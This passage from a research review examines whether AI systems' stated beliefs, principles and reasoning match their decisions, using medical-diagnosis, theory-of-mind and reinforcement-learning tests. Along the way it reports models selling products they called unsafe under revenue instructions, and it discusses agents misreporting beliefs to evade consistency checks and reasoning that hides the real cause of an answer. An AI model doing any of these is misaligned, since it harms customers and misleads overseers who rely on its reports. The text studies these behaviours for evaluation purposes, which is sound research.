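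The researchers also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly failed this test. The stated probabilities were therefore incomplete but useful guides to the stronger models' decisions. Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily do well on the check of averages described above, so having coherent beliefs is separate from having beliefs that explain decisions.

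### Inferring a model's costs from its decisions

If the stated probabilities are good enough, a researcher can use them to work out what the model's decisions imply about its aims. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this with the same four tasks and models. They assumed that each decision has an expected cost, where p is the stated probability of illness:

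| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Diagnose the condition | (1 − p) × cost of a false positive |
| Rule it out | p × cost of a false negative |
| Defer | cost of deferring |

Suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for deferring. Ruling out the condition has the lowest expected loss when p, the probability of the condition, is below 12.5%. Diagnosing it is best above 50%, and deferring is best in between. A researcher who doesn't know the losses can infer their ratios from where the model switches. If it switches from ruling out to deferring at 12.5%, the loss for a false negative must be eight times the loss for deferring. If it switches from deferring to diagnosing at 50%, the loss for a false positive must be twice the loss for deferring. The loss for a false negative is therefore four times the loss for a false positive.

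Real decisions don't switch that cleanly, so the researchers assumed that a model picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(−expected cost). They then found the costs that made the model's actual decisions most likely. They also asked the models what costs they would use, both in general and for particular patients. The table shows the share of decisions that were optimal under each set of costs. For the last column, the prompt included the model's own probability from a separate conversation, and the researchers inferred the costs again from the new decisions.

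| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, per patient | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

All the models' stated costs made false negatives look worse, relative to false positives, than their decisions implied. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated costs predicted decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would be right a third of the time.

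But the comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. In some tasks, some models deferred on almost every patient. Costs that make deferring the best choice every time would match nearly all of those decisions but reveal little about how the model weighs the two kinds of error. For Llama 4 Scout, the inferred costs did barely better than the costs it stated for each patient. A fairer comparison would test the inferred costs on held-out patients and report how well "always defer" does.

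The inferred costs did not depend much on the exact probabilities. Adding random errors of about 10% to the probabilities changed the median cost ratios by no more than 2.5%.

The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The inferred ratios usually moved towards the target, but some stopped short, some overshot and a minority moved the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning landed near the target most often, and DeepSeek R1 moved the wrong way most often. Simulations that assumed full compliance predicted the actual benefit of the instruction moderately well (r = 0.56). The correlation rose to 0.91 when the simulations used costs inferred from the models' new decisions, but this isn't a forecast because it relies on behaviour already observed.

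Giving the models the true probability of illness was meant to correct their beliefs, but it also changed their apparent aims. They deferred less often when the prompt contained a probability, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. When simulations assumed that only the models' beliefs would change, the predicted benefit had a slightly negative correlation with the actual benefit (r = −0.26). When the simulations also allowed for the change in deferral, the correlation was 0.75.

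### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that newer models' decisions fit their beliefs more closely. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the hidden werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. Three questions were about how likely the event was, and 13 required a yes-or-no decision.

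For each case, the researchers inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the model's degree of belief. They assumed that the log-odds of a "yes" to decision j are

αⱼ + βⱼ × ln(z / (1 − z)),

where βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They fitted α and β on some cases. For new cases, they inferred z from the probability questions and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse.

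For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined. Allowing a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

These results could overstate how coherent weaker models are, because the researchers dropped any case in which one of the 16 answers was unreadable. Only 63% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases remained.

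A model can also be predictable without following its instructions. Smolin and Wilder tested this by describing the same decision in three ways:

- act if the probability is above 20%;
- a missed case costs four times as much as a false alarm;
- take a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

An agent that minimises its expected loss should act at the same probability in all three versions. When the decision was a bet, weaker models often needed a higher probability to act. The α and β for each question can account for this shift, so it doesn't make the predictions less accurate. The shift mostly disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to acting at the thresholds it was given.

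The result may be more favourable because the models were newer, but the tasks were also easier. The models had no option to defer, and the researchers did not ask them to describe their own costs, which the models in the medical study did worst at.

### When beliefs and preferences do not work together

Both studies rely on a model's statements about probabilities. The economists Echenique and Saito devised a test that uses only choices. A chooser divides a budget between tickets that each pay out in one state of the world, such as rain. The test checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function could explain all the purchases, assuming that extra money never becomes more valuable as the chooser gets richer.

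Suppose a system states that rain and dry weather are equally likely, so its stated beliefs are coherent. It then makes two sets of purchases:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 8 rain, 16 dry |

These purchases pass GARP, the test for spending a budget, because the second purchase was far too expensive for the first budget. A single ranking of the bundles can therefore explain both. But with the small budget, the system bought more rain tickets even though they cost twice as much as dry tickets, which makes sense only if it considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. With the large budget, it bought more dry tickets when those cost twice as much, which makes sense only if it considers dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. No single belief can explain both purchases, and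 the belief the system stated doesn't explain either of them.

A reasonable explanation could be that the system needed a fixed amount of money for repairs when it rained, which would make rain tickets especially valuable until it had covered that amount. Echenique and Saito have a version of the test that allows the value of money to differ between states.

Andrews notes that nobody appears to have run the test on language models. He proposes measuring the size of a failure by shrinking the larger payout in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. In the example, each larger payout is twice the smaller one, so it has to shrink to half its size, which gives an index of 0.5. A system with no contradictions would score 1.

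### General principles and concrete cases

Stated aims are often general principles. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared 23 such principles with choices in specific scenarios. The researchers asked about each principle in ten wordings and calculated how often the model endorsed the principle and how often it chose the matching option in the scenarios. If a model endorsed a principle 90% of the time and followed it 50% of the time, the deviation would be 0.40.

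The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on reciprocity, such as returning favours (0.62), and least on equality and fairness (0.20). On one question about risk its deviation was 1.00, a complete reversal.

Chance would explain some of this deviation. If a model were evenly split on both kinds of question and each rate came from ten answers, the average deviation would be about 0.18.

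A general question and its matching scenario also don't always measure the same thing. One general question asked the model to predict whether other people value looks over money in a partner. In the matching scenario, the model was told it was "Peter" and had to say which of two women he liked. Another general question asked whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in jobs. In its scenario, the model had to complete a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he", with no neutral option. A model that accepts sacrificing one person to save five might also have a reason to refuse when the car in the scenario would hit two people instead of one.

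The most important objection is that the scenarios were hypothetical. Gu and colleagues call the answers revealed preferences, but the answers had no consequences, so the study compared two kinds of stated preference. It shows that a model's general principles can poorly predict its answers about particular cases, but it did not test whether they predict its actions.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, tested behaviour closer to an action in *Knowing it's unsafe, and selling it anyway*. Three open models sold hazardous products far more often when told to maximise revenue, although they called the same products unsafe when asked directly. The models could therefore recognise the danger, so better product information alone might not have stopped the sales.

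The models' preferences may still have been coherent. A salesperson can believe that a heater is dangerous and still sell it because the manager demands more revenue. One set of beliefs and aims could explain both the warning and the sale if obeying the instruction mattered more to the model than the customer's safety.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning could reveal why it sold the heater, but only if the text reflects what led to the decision. The model might sell the heater because it was told to raise revenue, and then write about the heater's good reviews.

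Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning reports what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose a researcher asks 100 multiple-choice questions, then repeats them with a note that a professor favours option C. The model changes its answer to C on 40 questions, but on only 5 when the questions are repeated without the note, so the note caused about 35 of the changes. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of the 40 cases, the model left out a cause of its answer at least 25 times. Even when the reasoning mentions the note, it may not describe the influence honestly. For example, it could quote the professor and falsely claim to disregard the opinion.

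Researchers can also change the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it, and then let the model answer. If the answer never changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. However, the inserted text may be unlike anything the model would have written, so the model's response to it may not be typical.

Smolin and Wilder avoided this problem by using only reasoning that the models wrote themselves. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, without asking them for a probability, and then collected several probability estimates after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in the estimates for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Decisions were also usually easier to predict from probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decision than from probabilities that followed different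 reasoning about the same case.

Because chance determined which reasoning the model wrote, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the text affected the answer. It is weaker evidence that the text included all of the model's reasons. For example, a model might distrust a Werewolf player because of the player's name but write about the player's suspicious votes every time. The text would then raise the model's estimate that the player is a werewolf without mentioning the name. Changing only the name would expose the bias.

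More reasoning may also help a model describe its own aims. In the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, the general costs that GPT-5 stated matched 58% of its decisions with high reasoning and 24% with minimal reasoning. But the reasoning setting may have changed the decisions as well as the description. Prolific found that one of its three models changed its answer when allowed to reason first, so reasoning can be part of how a model decides. It would therefore be a mistake to use the reasoning from one run to explain a decision the model made without reasoning.

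### Innocent explanations of a gap

A system's actions can differ from its statements for several reasons besides incoherence or dishonesty. The table uses the example of a sales assistant that calls a heater unsafe but sells it.

| Explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | The safety question was about a child's bedroom, but the customer has a workshop | Use the same product, customer and purpose in both |
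| Changed information | The sales prompt mentions that the manufacturer has repaired the fault | Give the same facts in both, and ask about safety in the sales setting too |
| Inability | The sales program has no way to refuse an order | Check that the assistant can refuse when told to |
| Instruction | The prompt demands as much revenue as possible | Repeat the sale without the demand, and with an instruction to put safety first |
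| Noise | The assistant calls the heater unsafe only 60% of the time | Repeat both questions in fresh conversations |

The results can also show how much each explanation contributes. Suppose the assistant calls the heater unsafe in 95% of runs, but sells it in 70% of runs with the demand for revenue and 10% of runs without the demand. The demand raises the sales rate by 60 percentage points. If the assistant also calls the heater safe when asked in the sales setting, the demand has changed its stated belief as well as its decision. The assistant may have revised its assessment of the heater, or it may be misreporting that assessment.

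Yamin and colleagues point out that their consistency tests would not detect a sufficiently sophisticated agent that deliberately misreported its beliefs. An assistant that wanted to sell a heater it believed was unsafe could call it safe and then sell it, and its words and actions would agree. To detect this, a researcher needs evidence from outside the sale, such as what the assistant says about the heater when it has nothing to gain from the customer's decision.

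## Testing the system's model of other minds

A system's model of other minds is its representation of what other people believe, want and will do. Psychologists call the ability to form such a model theory of mind. It is useful for testing coherence because a person's belief affects what she will say, what she will do and whether she deserves blame. A researcher can ask the system about each of these separately and check whether the answers agree. The researcher also writes the story used in the test, and so decides what the person in it has and hasn't seen.

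### The false-belief task

Suppose Priya leaves a parcel in the blue locker and goes home. While she is away, the caretaker moves it to the red locker. A child or an AI system asked where Priya believes the parcel is should answer "blue". One that answers "red" has given the parcel's location instead of her belief. If Priya had watched the move, "red" would be both the parcel's location and her belief, so the question would not detect this mistake.

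The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of task in 1983. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes such stories as highly artificial but important, because they reveal whether children understand that what people think depends on their perspective.

### Scoring consistency separately from correctness

A single story can support several linked questions. Suppose Priya's brother asks her where to collect the parcel, and she wants him to find it.

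1. **Belief:** Which locker does Priya believe the parcel is in? (Blue.)
2. **Action:** Which locker will she send her brother to? (Blue.)
3. **Judgment:** She sent him to the blue locker. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)
4. **Counterfactual:** If she had watched the caretaker move the parcel, which locker would she have sent him to? (Red.)

The answers about belief, action and judgment are consistent if one belief explains all three. If Priya believes the parcel is in the blue locker, she will send her brother there, and doing so is reasonable. If she knows it is in the red locker, she will send him there, and sending him to the blue one would be unreasonable. The other six possible combinations of answers are inconsistent.

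| Belief | Action | Reasonable? | If she had watched | Consistent? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Blue | Yes | Red | yes | 4 of 4 |
| Blue | Blue | Yes | Blue | yes | 3 of 4 |
| Red | Red | No | Red | yes | 1 of 4 |
| Red | Blue | Yes | Red | no | 3 of 4 |
| Blue | Red | No | Red | no | 2 of 4 |

A system that answers "red" whenever it can is consistently wrong, because it treats Priya as if she knew everything in the story. A system that answers "red" when asked what she believes but gets everything else right scores much higher, yet no single belief attributed to Priya explains its answers. The counterfactual question tests whether the system bases her belief on what she saw. A system that still answers "blue" may be assuming that people always expect things to be where they left them.

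The consistency score is the share of stories in which the first three answers fit one belief. Random answers would score 25%. Accurate answers also agree by chance, so the baseline should allow for accuracy. If a system answers the three questions correctly with probabilities a, b and c, and its errors are independent, then

Expected consistency = abc + (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c).

A system that is right 90% of the time on each question would score 73%. Only a score clearly above that would be evidence that its answers come from the same belief.

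### SimpleToM and later results

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The models were asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so a model has to infer what Mary knows from the fact that she can't see into the can. Language models wrote 3,600 candidate stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators approved.

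A later version of the paper added models released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Action | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

In at least 34% of the stories, GPT-5 must have recognised that the character was unaware of the problem and then predicted what an aware person would do. The three averages are much less informative about how often it answered all three questions correctly, which could be anywhere from 3% to 40% of stories. For some of the models, the researchers therefore also recorded the first question each model got wrong in each story. Most of these models answered all three questions correctly in only a very small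 share of stories. But this method counts a model that gives three wrong answers as failing on awareness, even if the answers are consistent with each other.

Judgment scores far below 50% suggest that many models judged the characters as if they knew about the problem. Rewording the question did not raise the scores of three leading models above 30%. Asking models to think step by step helped in some cases, but the reasoning could overlook the key fact. In one story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep a safe distance, even though he couldn't see the snake.

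The near-perfect awareness scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues left out stories in which the character knows the facts, because a model could answer those correctly by tracking the world instead of the character's belief. That is true of a single story, but pairing a story about a sealed can with a matching one about a transparent jar would catch a model that always gives the same answer.

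*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found a similar gap in three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on awareness, 28.9% on action and 26.2% on judgment. The same model had scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% in *SimpleToM*. The size of the gap may depend on how researchers collect the answers, since Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of having the model write one.

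A model that identifies beliefs well but uses them badly on one dataset may not do so on another. On OpenToM, which uses longer stories with several characters, the gap between the two skills ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, where characters' mental states change over time, Qwen2.5 7B did 7.3 points better on questions about those changes than on identifying the states.

### Testing for a theory

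Correct answers might come from many separate habits instead of a general understanding of people. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, propose testing whether a model has a theory, meaning one set of principles about how beliefs and desires cause behaviour that it applies in every situation. They set three criteria:

- **Coherence**, in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this subject: the model combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically when it predicts actions.
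- **Abstractness:** it applies the same principles when the surface details change.
- **Consistency:** its predictions from mental states to actions match its inferences from actions to mental states.

A system's theory of other minds need not match the human one to be coherent. Suppose a system predicts that people choose the fruit they dislike. It would score badly against human answers. But if it also infers that a man who picks an apple dislikes apples, it is using the same strange principle to predict choices from preferences and to infer preferences from choices.

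To test for coherence, the researchers used a setting called ContainerWorld. John stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what the containers hold, what John believes they hold and which fruit he likes. There are 9 possible contents, 9 beliefs and 3 sets of desires, which makes 243 combinations. The researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" with a simple rule for human behaviour, which is that John walks to the basket only if he believes that it has fruit he likes and the box doesn't.

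GPT-4o's answers matched this rule better than they matched simpler rules that ignored beliefs, desires or distance. However, the rule predicts "box" 85% of the time, so only 36 of the 243 questions could distinguish the rule from always answering "box".

To test for abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues replaced the fruit with films. In MovieWorld, Alex chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action romance, so every case has a counterpart in ContainerWorld. GPT-4o's predictions in the two worlds correlated at only 0.48. When it inferred mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's principles are not abstract.

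The two worlds are not fully equivalent, though. John can take an apple from a mixed box and leave the oranges, but Alex can't watch only the action half of an action romance. If he dislikes romance, it may make sense to wait for a pure action film. The wording of the prompts may also matter. In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they asked which container John "would" take fruit from but which film Alex "should" go to. "Should" could be a request for advice, and good advice would depend on what the films really are. If the 2026 version kept this wording, it could explain some of the difference between the worlds.

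The strictest test for consistency uses Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief).

Suppose John likes apples, dislikes oranges and believes the basket holds apples. A model predicts a 90% chance that he will walk to the basket if he believes the box holds only oranges, 20% if he believes it holds both and 10% if he believes it holds only apples. If the three beliefs are equally likely before he moves and he walks to the basket, the probability that he believes the box holds only oranges is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 75%. If the model gives 20% when asked for this probability, it is not using the same principles to infer beliefs from actions as it uses to predict actions from beliefs.

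GPT-4o failed this test in both worlds. In the 2025 version, the correlation in MovieWorld between its direct answers and those calculated from its predictions was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs. In ContainerWorld, neither correlation was positive.

A more generous test puts the inferred belief or desire back into the prompt and checks whether the model then predicts the observed action. In MovieWorld, GPT-4o passed 81% of the time for beliefs and 84% for desires. Muchovej and colleagues treat anything clearly below 100% as a failure, which is too strict because they asked about every combination, including actions that their own rule for human behaviour can't explain. If John likes both fruits, for instance, no belief gives him a reason to cross the room. A model that followed the rule perfectly could pass at most 83% of the questions about beliefs and 72% of those about desires.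 The low correlations are better evidence of inconsistency, although they also include these unexplained actions.

The study tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers expect other models to perform similarly but leave the question open. Repeating the study with newer models would require few resources.

### Altered and adversarial stories

Small changes to a familiar story can show whether a model is relying on a memorised pattern. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2024 study by Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. But in 2023, Ullman found that GPT-3.5 often failed when he altered such tasks. In a classic version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5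 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

These models are several generations old, but the method is still useful. The researcher should score the original and the altered story as a pair and count a success only if both answers are right. A model that always answers "chocolate" gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs.

In adversarial testing, a program generates many variations of a story, gives them to the model and keeps those the model gets wrong. This can find weaknesses that a researcher would not think of. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shapira and colleagues that found failures under adversarial tests. But the failure rate on the selected stories is a poor estimate of the rate on ordinary ones. As in a search for cycles, some failures may be noise, so the researcher should repeat the selected stories in fresh conversations.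 People should also check that each story still has one correct answer.

### Three causes of failure

A system may fail a story-based test of its model of other minds because it can't follow the story, because it has no such model, or because it has one but doesn't apply it. Each cause needs its own control question.

| Cause | Control question | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble following the story | Where is the parcel now, and was Priya there when the caretaker moved it? | Wrong answers about these facts |
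| No model of minds | Where does Priya believe the parcel is, in the original story and in one where she watched the move? | Right about the facts, but the same belief in both stories |
| A model that is not applied | Where will Priya send her brother, given the system's own earlier answer about her belief? | Right about the facts and the belief, but wrong about the action without the reminder |

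Models seem to make many of their errors on altered tasks because they misunderstand the physical situation, according to later work described in *Understanding Large Language Models*. For example, a model might not realise that people can see through a transparent bag. In other cases, models understand the setting but not the people in it. *ToMAS* (2026) cites studies in which models scored above 80% on questions about a shared task but below 40% on questions about what their partner knew.

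Experiments with reminders suggest that models sometimes fail to apply what they know. When Gu, Tafjord and colleagues included GPT-4o's own answer about awareness in the prompt, its score on actions rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, but its score on judgments reached only 42.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9% on actions and 84.1% on judgments. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the connections between how models represent beliefs and how they plan are brittle and often depend on explicit prompting.

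A reminder may also give away the answer by signaling that awareness matters. Another control is to insert the opposite belief. If the model then predicts the opposite action, it can apply a belief supplied in the prompt. Saxena and colleagues caution that a recovery does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that a continued failure does not prove it lacks the ability.

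When a model keeps failing even after being told the characters' mental states, the cause is hard to identify. With a table of every character's mental states in the prompt, GPT-oss 20B scored only 14.5% on DynToM questions with seven or eight options, which is close to guessing. The model must have had some difficulty besides identifying the mental states, perhaps in reasoning about changes over time or in using the table.

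### Whether the system's own acts fit the beliefs it attributes

Choice tests show which outcomes a system picks. Researchers can also use datasets about other minds to check whether it treats people in a way that fits the beliefs it attributes to them. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that reads that a restaurant's burgers contain a banned growth hormone. If it assumes that an athlete who eats there has read this too, it won't warn him.

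In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) compared models' predictions with their actions in games. Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point and a loss −1. Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 97% of the time, yet it scored 0.97 points per round less than the best possible player, about the same as a player choosing at random. If it had played the winning reply to its own predictions, it would have scored only 0.05 points per round less than the best possible player.

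A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse. It finished 0.07 points per round below the best score, although it predicted the opponent's move correctly only 64% of the time. Its moves fitted the opponent better than its stated predictions did, so those predictions were a poor guide to whatever information it used to play.

*EnactToM* (2026) comes close to a direct test with more realistic tasks. Agents must coordinate in a simulated environment and answer questions about their partners' beliefs. On the hard tasks, Gemini Pro answered 63.3% of the belief questions correctly but completed only 6.7% of the tasks, and none of the seven models completed any task reliably across repeated runs. However, an agent can understand its partner and still fail because it plans badly or misuses a tool, so comparing the two success rates does not show whether a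 particular action fitted the belief the agent attributed to its partner.

A direct test of this could use the parcel story. The system manages the lockers and has an instruction to help residents. Priya is on her way to collect the parcel, and the system can send her a message or stay silent. Each message uses up part of a small daily allowance, which gives the system a reason not to send unnecessary ones. The caretaker moved the parcel while Priya was away in one version and while she watched in the other. The researcher runs each version many times and, in separate conversations, asks the system where Priya believes the parcel is.

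Suppose the system answers that Priya is mistaken in 96% of runs when she was away during the move and 4% of runs when she watched it. If it tells her about the move in 90% of runs in the first case and 5% in the second, its actions fit the beliefs it attributes to her. If the rates are 90% and 88%, it is being helpful, but there is little sign that her belief affects what it does.

The researcher can then change the aim by telling the system it is playing a game in which Priya must not find the parcel. Now it should stay silent when she is mistaken. A system that behaves the same way under both instructions isn't combining her belief with its aim. If it is told to help Priya but stays silent mainly when she is mistaken, it may be using her false belief against her.

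## Scoring coherence from behaviour alone

Most of the tests described so far rely on a language model's answers to questions. A program trained to move through a simulated world can't answer questions, so a researcher has to judge from its movements alone whether it is pursuing a goal.

### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose a cleaning robot works in two rooms, a kitchen and a hall. Its state is the room it is in. Every minute it takes one of two actions, staying or moving to the other room. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, so the robot has four possible policies.

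| Policy | In the kitchen | In the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen-seeker | stay | move |
| Hall-seeker | move | stay |
| Pacer | move | move |
| Sitter | stay | stay |

A reward function assigns a number to whatever can happen in a minute, for example 1 if the robot ends the minute in the kitchen and 0 if it ends the minute in the hall. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t minutes from now counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher total from any starting state. The kitchen-seeker is optimal for the example reward.

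### Any policy is optimal for some reward

A researcher might try to find out whether the pacer has a goal by searching for a reward function that it maximises. That search always succeeds. Take any policy π and define

R(s, a) = 1 if a is the action that π takes in state s, and 0 otherwise.

No policy can earn more than 1 per minute, so no discounted total can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy π earns 1 every minute, so it reaches this maximum and is optimal. For the pacer, the reward is 1 for moving and 0 for staying. The same construction gives a reward under which a broken robot that drives into a wall all day is optimal.

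Checking whether a system's behaviour fits some goal therefore doesn't test its coherence unless the researcher limits which goals count. The utility models fitted to language models' answers had such a limit, because each option had to keep the same score across many comparisons.

One possible restriction is to assign value only to the state at some final time, as in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Consider an agent that paces between the kitchen and the hall. In the last minute, it would move to the hall if it were in the kitchen, and to the kitchen if it were in the hall. The first choice implies that the hall is worth at least as much as the kitchen, and the second implies the reverse, so the two rooms must be worth the same. But then every policy is optimal, and the fit doesn't distinguish this agent's policy from any other.

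### Comparing random goals with random actions

Instead of asking whether a suitable goal exists, a researcher can ask how many goals would lead to the policy. This proposal comes from dx26 (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, the first of two forum posts from the Astra Fellowship, a research programme in which Richard Ngo mentored the project. The score is

C(π) = P(π if goals are random) / P(π if actions are random).

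The score for a policy is a ratio of two probabilities. The numerator is the probability of getting that policy by drawing a reward function at random and then picking a policy that is optimal for it. The denominator is the probability of getting it by picking an action at random for each state. A score above 1 means that optimising a random reward function produces the policy more often than picking actions at random does.

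Suppose the reward for ending a minute in each room is a random number between −1 and 1. The kitchen gets the higher number half the time, in which case the kitchen-seeker is the optimal policy. Random actions produce the kitchen-seeker one time in four, so its score is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2. The pacer is optimal only if the two numbers are exactly equal, which has a probability of 0, so its score is 0.

Direct calculation soon becomes impractical, because ten states with four actions each already allow 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million. The posts therefore use a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into groups. Half of its training policies come from random goals and half from random actions, and it estimates the probability p that a given policy came from a random goal. By Bayes' rule, the score is p/(1 − p). A perfect classifier would give the kitchen-seeker p = ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔, so the score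 is again 2.

### Small random worlds

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) reports that the researchers first tried this on 10,000 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, at least one action left the program where it was. The researchers solved half of the worlds for a random reward function and filled in random actions for the other half.

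The classifier never saw the rewards. Its most useful feature was how often a policy stayed in one state indefinitely, followed by how many onward routes were open from the states it visited, and then how long it took to settle into a loop. Policies from random goals stayed put less often and kept more routes open. This makes sense because a policy that stops in the first state it reaches will usually miss a better one further on.

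The method worked less well in other worlds. The researchers made the result of each action random, with arbitrary probabilities, and found optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions in one such world. Hardly any policy came up more than once. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so the ratio was of little use for telling them apart.

### Dense and sparse rewards in Taxi

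The second post moved to Taxi, a simulated town from OpenAI's Gym collection in which a program has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. It listed four ways to produce a policy, in order of how coherent the researchers expected the result to be:

| Source of the policy | What the researchers draw at random |
|---|---|
| Random actions | An action for each state |
| Dense rewards | A reward for every transition from one state to the next |
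| Sparse rewards | A reward for a small share of transitions, such as 1%, with almost none elsewhere |
| End rewards | A reward only for states that end the task |

Sparse rewards stand in for simple goals because a goal that depends on a few outcomes has a shorter description. A program trained on sparse rewards also has to plan further ahead to get any reward.

Finding the exact optimum for each reward function takes too long in larger worlds, so the researchers trained the policies by trial and error. The classifier might then have detected traces of the training method instead of coherence. To reduce this risk, they compared 50 policies trained with end rewards and 50 trained with dense rewards, using the same method and 1,000 episodes (attempts at the task) for each policy. They also withheld the policies' internal estimates of future reward from the classifier, because these were much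 smaller in the end-reward group and would have revealed which group a policy belonged to.

Two kinds of classifier learned to separate the groups. The more reliable was a graph neural network, which represents the world as a map of states linked by actions, but only about one in eight of its training runs succeeded.

### The hand-made cases

The researchers then gave a set of the successful classifiers three kinds of policy unlike the training examples:

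- policies trained for 20,000 episodes on Taxi's normal reward, which were close to optimal;
- policies that also searched ahead through possible moves before acting;
- copies of the near-optimal policies with 70 to 80 actions changed, so that they got stuck in loops.

The researchers expected the first two policies to look coherent and the third to look less so, and they report that the classifiers' results matched. They had to rely on intuition for the right answers because nobody had an independent measure of coherence for these policies. The results therefore show that the classifiers match the researchers' intuitions in three cases, but not that they measure the ratio, let alone coherence in general.

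The cases also have other possible explanations. A classifier that only detected out-of-place actions would also give the damaged copies lower scores. Taxi's normal reward is fairly sparse (20 points for a delivery, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off and −1 for anything else), so the near-optimal policies might resemble the end-reward examples because of how they were trained.

Another reason for doubt is that the classifiers' ratings rose as policies were trained on the normal reward for up to about 10,000 episodes, then declined with further training. Better-trained policies should not become less coherent. The researchers concluded that the classifiers do not generalise to policies trained for much longer than the examples. The near-optimal test cases had 20 times as much training as the examples.

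A better test would use worlds small enough for a researcher to calculate the ratio directly. A world with five states and three actions in each has only 243 policies, so the researcher could solve many random reward functions, estimate the ratio for every policy and compare it with the classifier's estimate.

### The result depends on which goals are possible

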